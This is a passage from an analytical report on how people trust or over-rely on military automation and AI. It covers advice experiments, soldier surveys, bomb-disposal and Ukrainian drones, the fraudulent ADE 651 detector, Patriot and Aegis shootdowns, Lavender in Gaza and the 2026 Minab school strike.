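| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
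| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Switched when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. The difference may be larger than this suggests, because wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer is right. If people did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, wrong advice misled cadets in about 11 percent of the cases where their first answer was right, and civilians in about 35 percent. These estimates are rough, and the cadets' figure is based on only 20 errors.

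Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, and far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This conclusion is less convincing, because the advice was correct in only about half the rounds. Rejecting correct advice in 45 percent of all rounds would mean rejecting it about nine times in ten. The count appears to include rounds in which correct advice matched the person's first answer, so there was nothing to change. Cadets probably had more of these rounds because they were more often right at first, so the similar totals could hide a real difference between the groups. The researchers also say that people may have kept their answers because they were confident, without distrusting the adviser.

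The cadets switched almost twice as often when the researchers said the adviser had been extensively tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to them. The civilians responded to neither the testing nor the type of adviser. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on tested equipment is sensible because it usually works better, but in this experiment the "extensively" tested adviser was no more accurate than the other one, so the habit didn't help. An officer with the same habit could be misled by a supplier who exaggerates how thoroughly a system has been tested.

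Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets may have done better because of their military education and training with AI, but say they can't prove it. The groups differed in many other ways. The cadets were all at one American academy, 72 percent of them were men, and they had chosen a military career. They may also have tried harder, because they were answering a request from their course director, while the civilians were answering a general survey. The cadets' much better practice scores are consistent with greater effort.

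The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex, age, attitudes to AI and background in AI. But five practice questions are a crude measure of skill or effort, so the adjustment may have removed only part of their influence. The analysis also weakens the case for AI education as the explanation, because people with more background in AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice once the researchers accounted for the other differences. However, the analysis looked for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a peak in the middle like the one in the larger survey. A trial that trained some cadets and not others would be a much better test.

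Another problem is that the surveys were three years apart, and chatbots came into wide use in between. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the later date partly explains the cadets' greater background in AI, but they reply that recognising aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. That is true, but people's willingness to accept an AI's advice could still have changed.

The cadets were also not serving operators. They had never used the adviser before, were not tired or under fire, and had no commander waiting for an answer. The experiment could not measure omission errors, such as missing an aircraft that the machine failed to flag. People always answered before receiving advice, and those who received none had no chance to reconsider.

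### Why the results differ

The results of these experiments seem to conflict on how much people over-trust machines, ranging from every participant in the staged fire to 8 percent of wrong-advice rounds among the cadets. Part of this comes from what the researchers counted. Holbrook and colleagues counted reversals only when the robot disagreed with the participant. The aircraft studies counted switches across all rounds with advice, or all rounds with wrong advice, including many that gave people no reason to switch.

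The chance to check the answer probably explains much of the rest. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could compare the wings and tail with a guide. In the drone task, the symbol had disappeared, and they had to rely on their memory of seeing it for 650 milliseconds. Even there, students who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started out more confident, averaging 66 compared with 49 for those who reversed. In the staged fire, people could see another way out but couldn't tell whether it was safe.

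People may also rely less on a machine when they have already committed to an answer. The drone and aircraft tasks both asked for an answer before giving any advice, which gives people something to defend and a reason to look at the evidence. People in the staged fire didn't have to choose an exit before seeing where the robot was pointing. Committing first clearly isn't enough to prevent over-reliance, since most people in the drone task gave up their first answer. But many real systems show their verdict first, so operators may never form a view of their own, and the drone and aircraft experiments could underestimate how much such operators rely on the machine.

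The third difference is the feedback people received. In the maze, people saw the robot fail before deciding whether to use it for the same job again, and about half of them stopped using it when survival was at stake. Half of the people in the main staged-fire experiment had also seen their robot fail, but at finding a meeting room, and they may have thought that an emergency robot would be better at emergencies. In the aircraft studies, people learned about their own ability from practice, but not about the adviser's. The drone task gave no feedback about either.

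No experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so this explanation is a reasonable guess. If it is right, high stakes alone do not keep people from trusting a bad machine, and people in the maze became more careful because they could recognise the failure and look for the exit themselves.

Feedback about real strikes can be worse than none. Holbrook and colleagues point out that a targeting system's accuracy is hard to measure if the military assumes the people killed in its strikes were combatants unless someone proves otherwise. An operator would then count most of the system's mistakes as successes and could keep trusting it however long he used it.

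## Surveys of soldiers and observation of weak machines in war

An experiment with an imagined drone tests how people respond to a machine's advice for a few minutes, so it can't show whether a platoon would carry the machine up a hill or keep using it after it had broken twice in a week. Surveys of soldiers and observation of units come closer to answering these questions, but their results often conflict. In surveys, soldiers set strict conditions for trusting a machine, yet units at war use many machines that don't meet them.

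### What soldiers say they would trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which teach the senior officers from whom the military picks its generals and admirals. The survey was a *conjoint experiment*, in which people rate imaginary options whose features the researcher has mixed at random. Each officer read nine versions of a war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology against an equally strong enemy. These varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision and the number of civilians killed. After each version, officers rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

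Because the features vary independently, a researcher can estimate the effect of one by averaging over the others. For instance, comparing every version with full autonomy to every version with shared control shows how much full autonomy changed trust.

| Feature | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0–2 deaths | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
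| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy | Control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| Use for gathering intelligence | Use for strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |

It made no clear difference whether the technology worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or which other countries had it.

The officers' trust ratings were mostly a little above the neutral point of 0.5, although Lushenko describes the officers as sceptical. Even fully autonomous versions averaged 0.59, as did those with moderate precision. Versions with the most civilian deaths averaged 0.47. So the officers leaned towards trust, but trusted a version less when they had a specific reason to.

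The survey is less informative about weak machines, because "moderate" was the lowest level of precision in it. Before giving their rating, officers also learned how many people had died, which a commander can't know when deciding whether to use a machine. Lushenko draws conclusions about AI that advises leaders on strategy, but the scenario described a technology that an army uses in battle.

Younger respondents seemed more ready to accept a weak tool. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that nearly 500 US officer cadets took the same survey as the senior officers, of whom nearly 100 gave usable answers, and that the cadets trusted the technology more. The cadets, few of whom could have had to explain a misidentified target to a superior, were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission.

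In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), Lushenko called it a serious problem that officers can approve systems they don't trust. This isn't necessarily a problem when the tool is weak, because a commander may rightly expect a robot to fail often and still prefer to send it instead of a person.

Australian officer cadets were much less willing to deploy with potentially lethal robots when humans had less control over them. In *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Galliott and Wyatt report a 2019 survey of more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The survey asked whether they would deploy in a team with such robots at four levels of independence. About 3 percent were unwilling when a human controlled every function, and 6 percent were unwilling when the robot performed some preprogrammed functions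 by itself. The share who were willing fell to 52 percent when the robot could decide how to use force in set areas without direct oversight.

The fourth robot could set its own tasks in any environment and learn from its mistakes. About 47 percent of trainees were unwilling to deploy with it (42 percent in the navy, 48 percent in the army and 50 percent in the air force), and many others were unsure. These figures don't support Galliott and Wyatt's statement that a majority would not deploy with it. The survey described the robot's decision-making as close to human level, so it wasn't a weak machine. The trainees' reluctance therefore seems to be about giving up control over force, and they might feel differently about a clumsy machine that only carries water.

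Still, they cared about performance. Some 86 percent called targeting accuracy an important risk, and 83 percent said the same of safety, compared with 59 percent for accountability.

For *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues gave four questionnaires to more than 130 soldiers, most of them American, after field exercises and online. In written answers, soldiers wanted a lethal autonomous weapon to tell friend from foe at least 90 percent of the time, and some wanted 100 percent. They worried about malfunctions, weather, battery life and lost network connections. Some would never use such a weapon, while others would let it identify, target and fire by itself.

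Soldiers' standards seemed lower when the questions were more specific. When asked how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its report of a target, they gave averages of 70 to 80 percent. If an AI's stated confidence is accurate, a quarter of the targets it reports with 75 percent confidence will be wrong. But only 22 people answered one of the two questionnaires and 10 the other, and "acting" covered several steps before firing. The difference could easily come from who answered and what they had in mind.

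The soldiers also asked for a system's record of successes and failures on similar missions, along with independent test results. Few of them ever get this information.

### Crewed aircraft or drones?

The best-known dispute about soldiers' trust concerns air support. In 2014 and early 2015, Macdonald and Schneider surveyed about 450 US troops who direct air strikes from the ground or help to do so (*Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, 2018). They separate *confidence*, the belief that a drone can do the job, from *trust*, the willingness to use it. Their "trust" is closer to intended reliance than to an attitude. When a mission was dangerous for both the aircrew and the troops below, 63 percent preferred an aircraft with a pilot on board.

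Askonas and Howard (2018), in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, replied that most of these troops had probably seldom worked with armed drones. They noted that US troops in Iraq and Afghanistan had suffered one documented friendly-fire incident from a drone, compared with dozens from crewed aircraft. But crewed aircraft also flew many more of the missions, as Askonas and Howard acknowledge, so these counts don't show which is safer. Howard had directed both kinds of aircraft in Iraq. He and Askonas expected trust to grow with familiarity, as did CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018).

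On average, drones carried out 20 percent of the strikes that Macdonald and Schneider's respondents had directed. Respondents with an above-average share preferred drones slightly more often, but the difference could easily be chance. Preference for drones was twice as high among those who had more contact with drone pilots, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either. The survey therefore neither confirms nor rules out that experience builds trust. It is also limited evidence about trust today, since both drones and the troops' familiarity with them have changed since 2015.

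These troops were choosing between a drone and a crewed aircraft that they knew well. Interviewees preferred one crewed A-10, an aircraft built to support ground troops, to ten remotely piloted aircraft. A bomb-disposal technician has a much worse alternative to the robot, so the two groups could have the same opinion of machines and still behave very differently.

### Machines that soldiers set aside

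In a 2020 field trial at Fort Carson in Colorado, a platoon tested armed robotic vehicles that soldiers commanded from inside another vehicle. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports that the drivers rated the robots' trustworthiness at 1.6 out of 7, and the gunners rated it at 3.5. Even after substantial training, the crews did many tasks by hand. The robots were slow in autonomous mode, and the displays had technical problems.

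Despite this, the four crews reached a qualifying score in 23 of 28 shooting tasks. The crews did well, but the result is weak evidence for the autonomy because they used so little of it. The gunners also gave the self-driving function a low rating, though they had never used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the gunners may have picked up the drivers' opinion, in which case one operator's bad experience could lower a whole crew's trust in a machine.

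Brewer and colleagues warn that soldiers will leave equipment "in the box" if they think it unreliable and unsafe. Segars and Rovira, writing for the Modern War Institute, describe something similar in a study at West Point, where 357 cadets could use Spot, a four-legged robot, during summer training. The cadets could give Spot spoken orders or ignore it. A researcher steered it by remote control while it appeared to act by itself, so the cadets never saw the mistakes that a truly autonomous robot would have made.

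Some platoons had to raid a group of buildings. Several abandoned Spot or kept it only as a backup, but many sent it ahead to scout, usually near the end of the exercise, and came to rely on it. One cadet said it had prevented a casualty by crossing an area with a trip mine. Other platoons had to push through thick woods to attack a vehicle. They gave up on Spot because they found it slower than they were, poor on rough ground and loud enough to warn the enemy.

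The platoons in the woods were probably right to leave Spot behind. The raiders who never gave it an order are a better example of disuse, since other platoons found it useful in the same task. Together, the two results show how much acceptance depends on the job, but they provide little evidence about trust in a robot that makes its own decisions.

Some machines break before soldiers can decide whether to trust them. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa and colleagues, 2025) describes a live-fire event in which 18 soldiers used drones to drop training rounds. The researchers had planned to compare groups whose drones performed well or badly, but the exercise ended when all three drones had broken. A weaponised four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of six soldiers completed a round of practice with it. The way the questionnaire answers grouped together also suggested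 that the questionnaire was not a clear measure of trust.

### Bomb-disposal robots in Iraq and Afghanistan

Bomb-disposal robots are the clearest case of soldiers continuing to use a machine despite its failures. Defense Industry Daily's *RadioShack Replaced* reported that in 2005 some American soldiers at the front were using children's toys to help look for roadside bombs. This suggests that a very crude machine could seem better than none. PBS's *Military expanding role of robots on the battlefield* reported that the US military had bought more than 6,000 ground robots since 2003, at an average of $100,000 to $200,000 each. Steve Roberson, a former Marine who then worked for a manufacturer, told PBS that he lost five in one seven-month tour.

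Bombs destroyed many of the robots. An officer told the U.S. Army that insurgents also learned to wait for the robot and shoot at it. A robot that blows up in place of a technician has done its job, so such losses don't necessarily count against the machine. Cliff Hudson, who coordinated the Pentagon's robotics programme, went further, saying in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Makers of ground robots ask for better sensors and communication links* that "every one lost is a soldier's life saved."

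That is almost certainly an overestimate. It assumes that a technician would otherwise have stood in the same place at the same moment and died. Teams may have sent robots on approaches that nobody would have made on foot, and some robots were lost in ways that threatened no one. A master sergeant told AFCEA that well over 100 people were alive because of robots, but admitted that the number was hard to calculate. The case for the robots still holds without Hudson's figure. If only one lost robot in ten prevented a death, each life saved would have cost $1 million to $2 million in robots.

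Manufacturers' numbers need similar care. In the Tufts Journal (2010), a vice president of the company that made the Talon robot said that robots disarmed roughly 75 percent of roadside bombs and that Talons had gone on 112,000 missions. Neither figure shows how often a robot got stuck, lost its signal or left the job to a technician. It is also easier to interview surviving operators and photograph working robots than to document failed missions, so public accounts probably make these machines look better than they were.

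Bomb technicians who use robots constantly still seem to recognise the robots' limits. A presentation from NDIA, a US defence industry association, includes remarks about robots from civilian bomb squads. One is "We always bring robots. Always." Another compares using a robot on a delicate device to driving a nail with a sledgehammer. If both views are common, the squads rely on robots for some tasks and not others, as operators with well-calibrated trust would.

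Operators' feelings might interfere with that judgment. The bomb-disposal personnel Carpenter interviewed said that attachment to their robots did not affect their work, according to the University of Washington's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*. They also described frustration, anger and sometimes sadness when a robot was destroyed. Carpenter worried that an operator might hesitate to risk a favourite machine, as PBS's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* reports. Hesitation would defeat the purpose of having the robot, but interviews with 23 people can't establish whether attachment ever changed what an operator did.

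### Drones and ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine's most common small attack drone is the first-person-view drone, a cheap aircraft that a pilot flies into the target while watching its camera feed. Watling and Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, reported in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60 to 80 percent of these drones did not reach their target, depending on the pilot's skill and the part of the front. They still attributed 60 to 70 percent of damaged or destroyed Russian equipment to small drones.

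Success rates depend on what counts as an attempt. Jajcay, a foreign volunteer who served in a Ukrainian drone unit, wrote in War on the Rocks in 2025 that 43 percent of its flights hit the intended target. The rate was between 20 and 30 percent when it included missions called off for reasons such as weather or technical faults. Many of the hits were on targets that another weapon had already struck. Jajcay thought mortars would often have achieved the same result, so the unit's drones should be compared with mortars rather than with having no weapon.

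Jamming is one of the main causes of failure. A drone's radio link is weakest near the end of its flight, when it drops low and approaches jammers around the target, so the pilot may lose the video feed in the last few seconds. With automatic terminal guidance, the pilot selects the target while the link still works. A computer on the drone then tracks the target in the camera image and steers towards it without further input from the pilot.

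Bondar (2025), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US research institute, reported that autonomous navigation of this sort raised the rate of successful engagements from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. That would cut the number of drones needed per hit from between five and ten to fewer than two. The figures don't come from a controlled trial, and crews may have saved guided drones for clear targets. Both armies also use long fibre-optic cables as an alternative to manual radio control and autonomous navigation. Jammers can't block the cables, but they add weight and can snag.

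During terminal guidance, a pilot without a link can't correct the computer if it loses the target behind smoke or switches to something nearby. All the checking therefore has to happen before the pilot hands over control, and often nobody sees the result.

Ukrainian ground robots carry supplies and wounded soldiers along routes that Russian drones watch. Most are driven remotely and have little autonomy, and drones, mines, mud and lost signals stop many of them. In November 2025, a Ukrainian medical battalion published the story of a robot that brought out a wounded soldier who had been stranded for 33 days. Earlier attempts had failed, and if this one had too, the public would probably never have heard of it. Videos of rescues can't establish a success rate because that requires a count of every robot sent out.

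### Why units accept machines that often fail

Soldiers most readily cite saving lives as a reason to use autonomous systems. Between 83 and 89 percent of the Australian trainees said that reducing harm to their own forces, allies and civilians was an important benefit. This argument is strongest when the machine makes a trip that a person would otherwise have to make.

A shortage of people can make even a slow robot attractive. An interviewee in Scientific American's *Are Military Bots the Best Way to Clear Improvised Explosive Devices* said there were too few bomb-disposal troops to be everywhere. Ukraine has been short of infantry for much of the war. But commanders who use robots as a stopgap can come to depend on them if they stop asking for more people.

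Jamming gives units a reason to accept autonomy in particular. Even a pilot who steers better than the computer with a clear video feed can't steer once jamming cuts the feed, so terminal guidance only has to perform better than an unsteered drone.

A unit can tolerate repeated failures when its machines are cheap. A basic attack drone costs around $500, so at the arrival rates that Watling and Reynolds reported, a unit spends $1,250 to $2,500 on drones for each one that reaches its target. Bomb-disposal robots were never cheap enough to lose this way, and units accepted them because of what they protected. Soldiers seem to care less about price than planners do. Only 27 percent of the Australian trainees rated lower costs as an important benefit.

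Orders and incentives can keep a machine in use whatever its operators think of it. Under a Ukrainian scheme, units earn points for hits confirmed on video and exchange the points for new drones. This rewards units that use drones well, but it also gives them a reason to choose targets that look good on camera and to record successes more carefully than failures.

### A bomb detector that detected nothing

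Although it wasn't autonomous, the ADE 651 shows that people can accept a device that doesn't work. It was a plastic grip with a swivelling antenna that was supposed to point towards explosives. It had no power source or working sensor, and small movements of the operator's wrist could swing the antenna. Iraq spent tens of millions of dollars on these devices, and police used them at checkpoints to decide which cars to search.

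In 2009, The New York Times reported that two of its employees had driven through nine checkpoints that used the ADE 651 with two rifles and ammunition in the car, and no one had found them. The Iraqi general in charge of the programme defended the device and said that putting dogs at all of Baghdad's checkpoints would be impractical. That difficulty was real, but it didn't justify using the ADE 651, since picking cars at random would have worked just as well and cost nothing.

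Using the device at checkpoints did little to expose the fraud. Almost no cars carry bombs, so the device seemed right when its antenna stayed still. When it pointed at a harmless car, the police could blame perfume or some other substance. A bomb that got through usually exploded somewhere else and was hard to trace to the officer who had let it pass.

Some officers used the device without trusting it. After a British court convicted the seller, James McCormick, of fraud in 2013, a policeman in Baghdad told the news agency AFP that everybody knew the device didn't work but that he had no other choice. Better information about its accuracy would not have changed his reliance on it. Iraq's prime minister ordered the police to stop using the detectors only in July 2016, after a truck bomb had killed more than 300 people in Baghdad.

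## Investigations of military misidentification and wrong targets

The policemen at Baghdad's checkpoints left almost no record of which cars they let through or why. But when a missile battery shoots down a friendly aircraft, investigators have radar recordings, radio logs and witnesses who must answer questions. They can often work out what the system reported, what its operators could have checked and what they did. This evidence makes it easier to tell over-reliance from other causes of the same error. Operators may accept a wrong answer because orders require it, because they have only seconds to decide, or because they have only false data. Their commanders may also know the error rate and accept it.

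### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that can identify, track and fire at aircraft and missiles, with or without an operator's approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an Iraqi one.

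The British Ministry of Defence published its inquiry into the Tornado shootdown in 2004. The aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait when the battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the battery's crew believed they were the target. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

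Before that minute began, the classification rules were already broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, though much tighter rules would have covered Iraq's. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. Their training had covered generic threats and had not taught them to recognise false alarms. The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

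Over-reliance explains only part of the Tornado shootdown. The crew that fired made a second check, which seemed to confirm the computer's wrong answer because the Tornado's transponder had failed. Waiting might have saved the Tornado, but a real missile could have killed the crew while they waited.

The F/A-18 was lost ten days later, after a computer wrongly reported an incoming ballistic missile. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the Army had responded to the loss of the Tornado by keeping launchers on standby so that they could not fire, but the battery was still in automatic firing mode. When the false track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, and the system fired as soon as it could, without an order to fire. If this account is right, the crew's fatal mistake was about the firing mode, and they might have doubted the track and still lost the chance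 to act on their doubts.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. According to Kahn and colleagues, the board found a series of human and machine failures, and judged that Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software did not suit the mission. The Army preferred automatic mode because it was faster, and its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default. That makes sense when many ballistic missiles are arriving, but in this war the board counted only nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks, against 41,000 coalition flights. It estimated that Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

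Because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy targets, even a very accurate classifier would have been dangerous. Suppose the batteries made 3 million observations of friendly aircraft and misclassified one in a million. They would have had three false alarms alongside the nine real attacks, so one alarm in four would have been false. A crew that fired at every alarm would eventually fire at a friendly aircraft. Whoever chose the default mode and the classification rules bears most of the responsibility for that.

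In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for decades, argued that the Army had known about the classification problem from tests but had not dealt with it properly. Crews spent their training on routine drills and got little practice in judging doubtful tracks. In Hawley's view, a semi-automatic system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, because the crew can refuse to fire but has learned little about when to refuse.

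Kahn and colleagues attribute the shootdowns to automation bias, which they trace to Army doctrine, rote training and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War. This is plausible, but they infer it from how the Army trained its crews and what happened, and none of this evidence measures how much the crews trusted Patriot. The system's record in 1991 was also weaker than its reputation, so any trust based on that war rested on unconfirmed success. The US General Accounting Office found in 1992 that strong evidence of a destroyed warhead existed for only about 9 percent of Patriot's engagements.

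### The Vincennes and the Navy's approach

The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made nearly the opposite mistake on 3 July 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, the Navy's counterpart to Patriot. Its recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code, but crew members reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

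The airliner had left an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, said the false military identification probably occurred because an operator kept his equipment pointed at the airport after the airliner had flown on, and so picked up another aircraft's military code. The inquiry found no such technical explanation for the reports that the airliner was descending, and suggested that the ship's crew, under stress, had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected. Kahn and colleagues note that the Vincennes was fighting Iranian ships at the time, that intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and that an Iraqi jet had hit another US ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

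Kahn and colleagues present the case as harm from a bias against automation. The label doesn't fit very well, because the crew misread what Aegis showed and thought they were acting on it, rather than choosing to reject it. The displays made misreading easier because the large screens didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to compare successive altitude figures on a small screen.

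Patriot and Aegis are useful to compare because they can do nearly the same things. Both can identify a track, pick out threats for a person to engage, or fire unless someone stops them. The Army made firing unless stopped its default. The Navy has several qualified sailors work to identify each track, and they can do this by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. Navy training material also warns that parts of the system may fail. Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation can make automation bias more or less likely, but that neither approach prevents every disaster.

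That conclusion seems right, though it rests on a few shootdowns in very different conditions. The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, so it doesn't show what the Vincennes crew had learned three years earlier. The manual warns sailors that friend-or-foe equipment may be faulty, but tells them to assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct reply doesn't come. A sailor can therefore distrust the equipment, follow the manual, and still shoot down a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed. More recently, the Navy's preference for human decisions didn't prevent the cruiser USS Gettysburg from shooting down a US jet that its crew mistook for a Houthi missile (TWZ, *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*).

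### Lavender in Gaza

There is much less public evidence about Lavender, a system that Israeli intelligence reportedly used to list suspected militants in Gaza. Most of it comes from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers whom Abraham interviewed for *'Lavender'* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said the system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. According to these sources, officers checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90 percent were correct. About two weeks into the war, the sources said, the army let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the data behind each name. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

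The Israeli military disputed this account, telling The Guardian that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to verify each target independently. The Guardian then reported on a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning to find members of Hamas. The lecture makes it harder to believe that no such tool existed. But the officer also said that people made the decisions, and the lecture is not evidence of how carefully analysts reviewed targets months later.

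Legal scholars disagree about the legal implications of the account, even if it is accurate. Schmitt (2024), in *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict*, treated Lavender as a tool that supports human decisions, so its lawfulness depends largely on what people did to verify a target before attacking. On this view, a 10 percent error rate doesn't by itself determine whether using Lavender is lawful, because a careful review could catch many of the errors, though a reviewer who only confirms that the target is a man would catch few. That check might reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his brother.

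The 10 percent figure is the share of marked people whom officers judged to have been marked wrongly. The comparable figure for the roadside detector was 93 percent, but its alarms led to an inspection, while Lavender's could lead to a bombing. Applied to 37,000 people, Lavender's 10 percent would mean 3,700 mistakes. But Abraham's sources said that commanders lowered the score needed for an attack when they wanted more targets, which would bring in people with weaker evidence against them and probably raise the error rate. One source also said that the developers had trained Lavender on data that counted some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. If the officers who checked the sample used a similarly loose definition, some of the 90 percent they judged to be correctly marked weren't fighters.

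If the sources are right, the army had measured an error rate, accepted it and told its officers to go ahead, so this was mostly not over-reliance by individual officers. The sources also said the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, a limit that more accurate identification would not have changed. The New York Times separately reported in December 2024 on an order that let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians.

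Workload doesn't fully explain the short reviews either. Spending ten minutes on each of 37,000 names would have taken 100 analysts about eight working days. Nobody outside the Israeli military knows how many analysts were available, and proper verification can take much longer than ten minutes. But the war lasted many months, so the army could probably have spent more than 20 seconds on each person if it had been willing to strike more slowly.

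### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, US forces apparently bombed a primary school in Minab, Iran. Nine months later, the Pentagon still hadn't released its findings, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The available information comes from reporters, satellite images and officials, most of whom spoke anonymously.

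Death counts differ. The monitoring group Airwars identified 157 victims by name, including 123 children, and estimated that 157 to 168 people died, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). O'Connor gives 156 deaths, including 120 children, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 in March. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). Airwars' figures are probably the most reliable because they are based on named victims.

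The target data described the building as part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, which it had once been. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* recounts that between 2013 and 2016 the building was fenced off from the base and gained public entrances, a sports field and brightly painted walls. But the US Defense Intelligence Agency still coded it as military. Officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, reportedly used that code to create coordinates for the strike without checking it against current images.

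They could have found the mistake in several ways. The school appeared in commercial satellite images and had been online for years. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, notes that a search of Iranian business listings also turned it up. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a program that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Others later reviewed the building, but nobody updated its entry.

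The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. The Pentagon also keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected places. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon office that updated the lists, told the Associated Press that people there knew the lists were out of date. The updates stopped after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office.

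Albergotti's sources said that human reviewers would normally look over targets in the final 24 to 48 hours before a strike, which was the last chance to catch the error. If something seemed odd, reviewers could ask for software to compare older and newer satellite images, but it isn't clear whether anyone did. The tool best suited to finding the change may therefore have been run only if a person noticed something first. It is also unclear whether Central Command did a separate, optional check of the underlying intelligence.

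Critics quickly blamed the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence, suggests targets and helps staff plan strikes. It was reportedly using Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Albergotti's sources disagreed. They said the base would have come from a target list that people had compiled over decades, and that the military used AI mainly to find moving or unknown targets. The article adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can process far more information. That claim goes too far, because software can find a school in a business directory only if someone has connected it to the directory and set it to search there.

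Maven could still have made the old mistake more dangerous. Just Security suggests that if Maven took in the outdated code without checking it, it may have made the code seem backed by analysis. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) similarly argues that AI can make existing failures worse without creating them. Both ideas are reasonable, but nobody has published evidence that a Maven screen made an officer more confident about this building.

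Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven's accuracy at recognising objects in images was about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and fell below 30 percent in adverse conditions. These figures are a reason to check Maven's suggestions about new targets, but they have little bearing on Minab, where the known error was an outdated database entry.

The pace of the campaign is another possible cause. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If a single team had reviewed 1,000 targets over the preceding 48 hours without a break, it would have had less than three minutes for each. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have extremely little time to review targets. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses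 warned Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control. Haste in February 2026 may have made a last-minute correction less likely, but it can't explain why the entry had been wrong for a decade.

American forces also hit wrong targets before they had Maven. In 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. These cases show that bad data and weak verification are enough to cause such disasters, though they don't rule out that AI contributed to the one in Minab.

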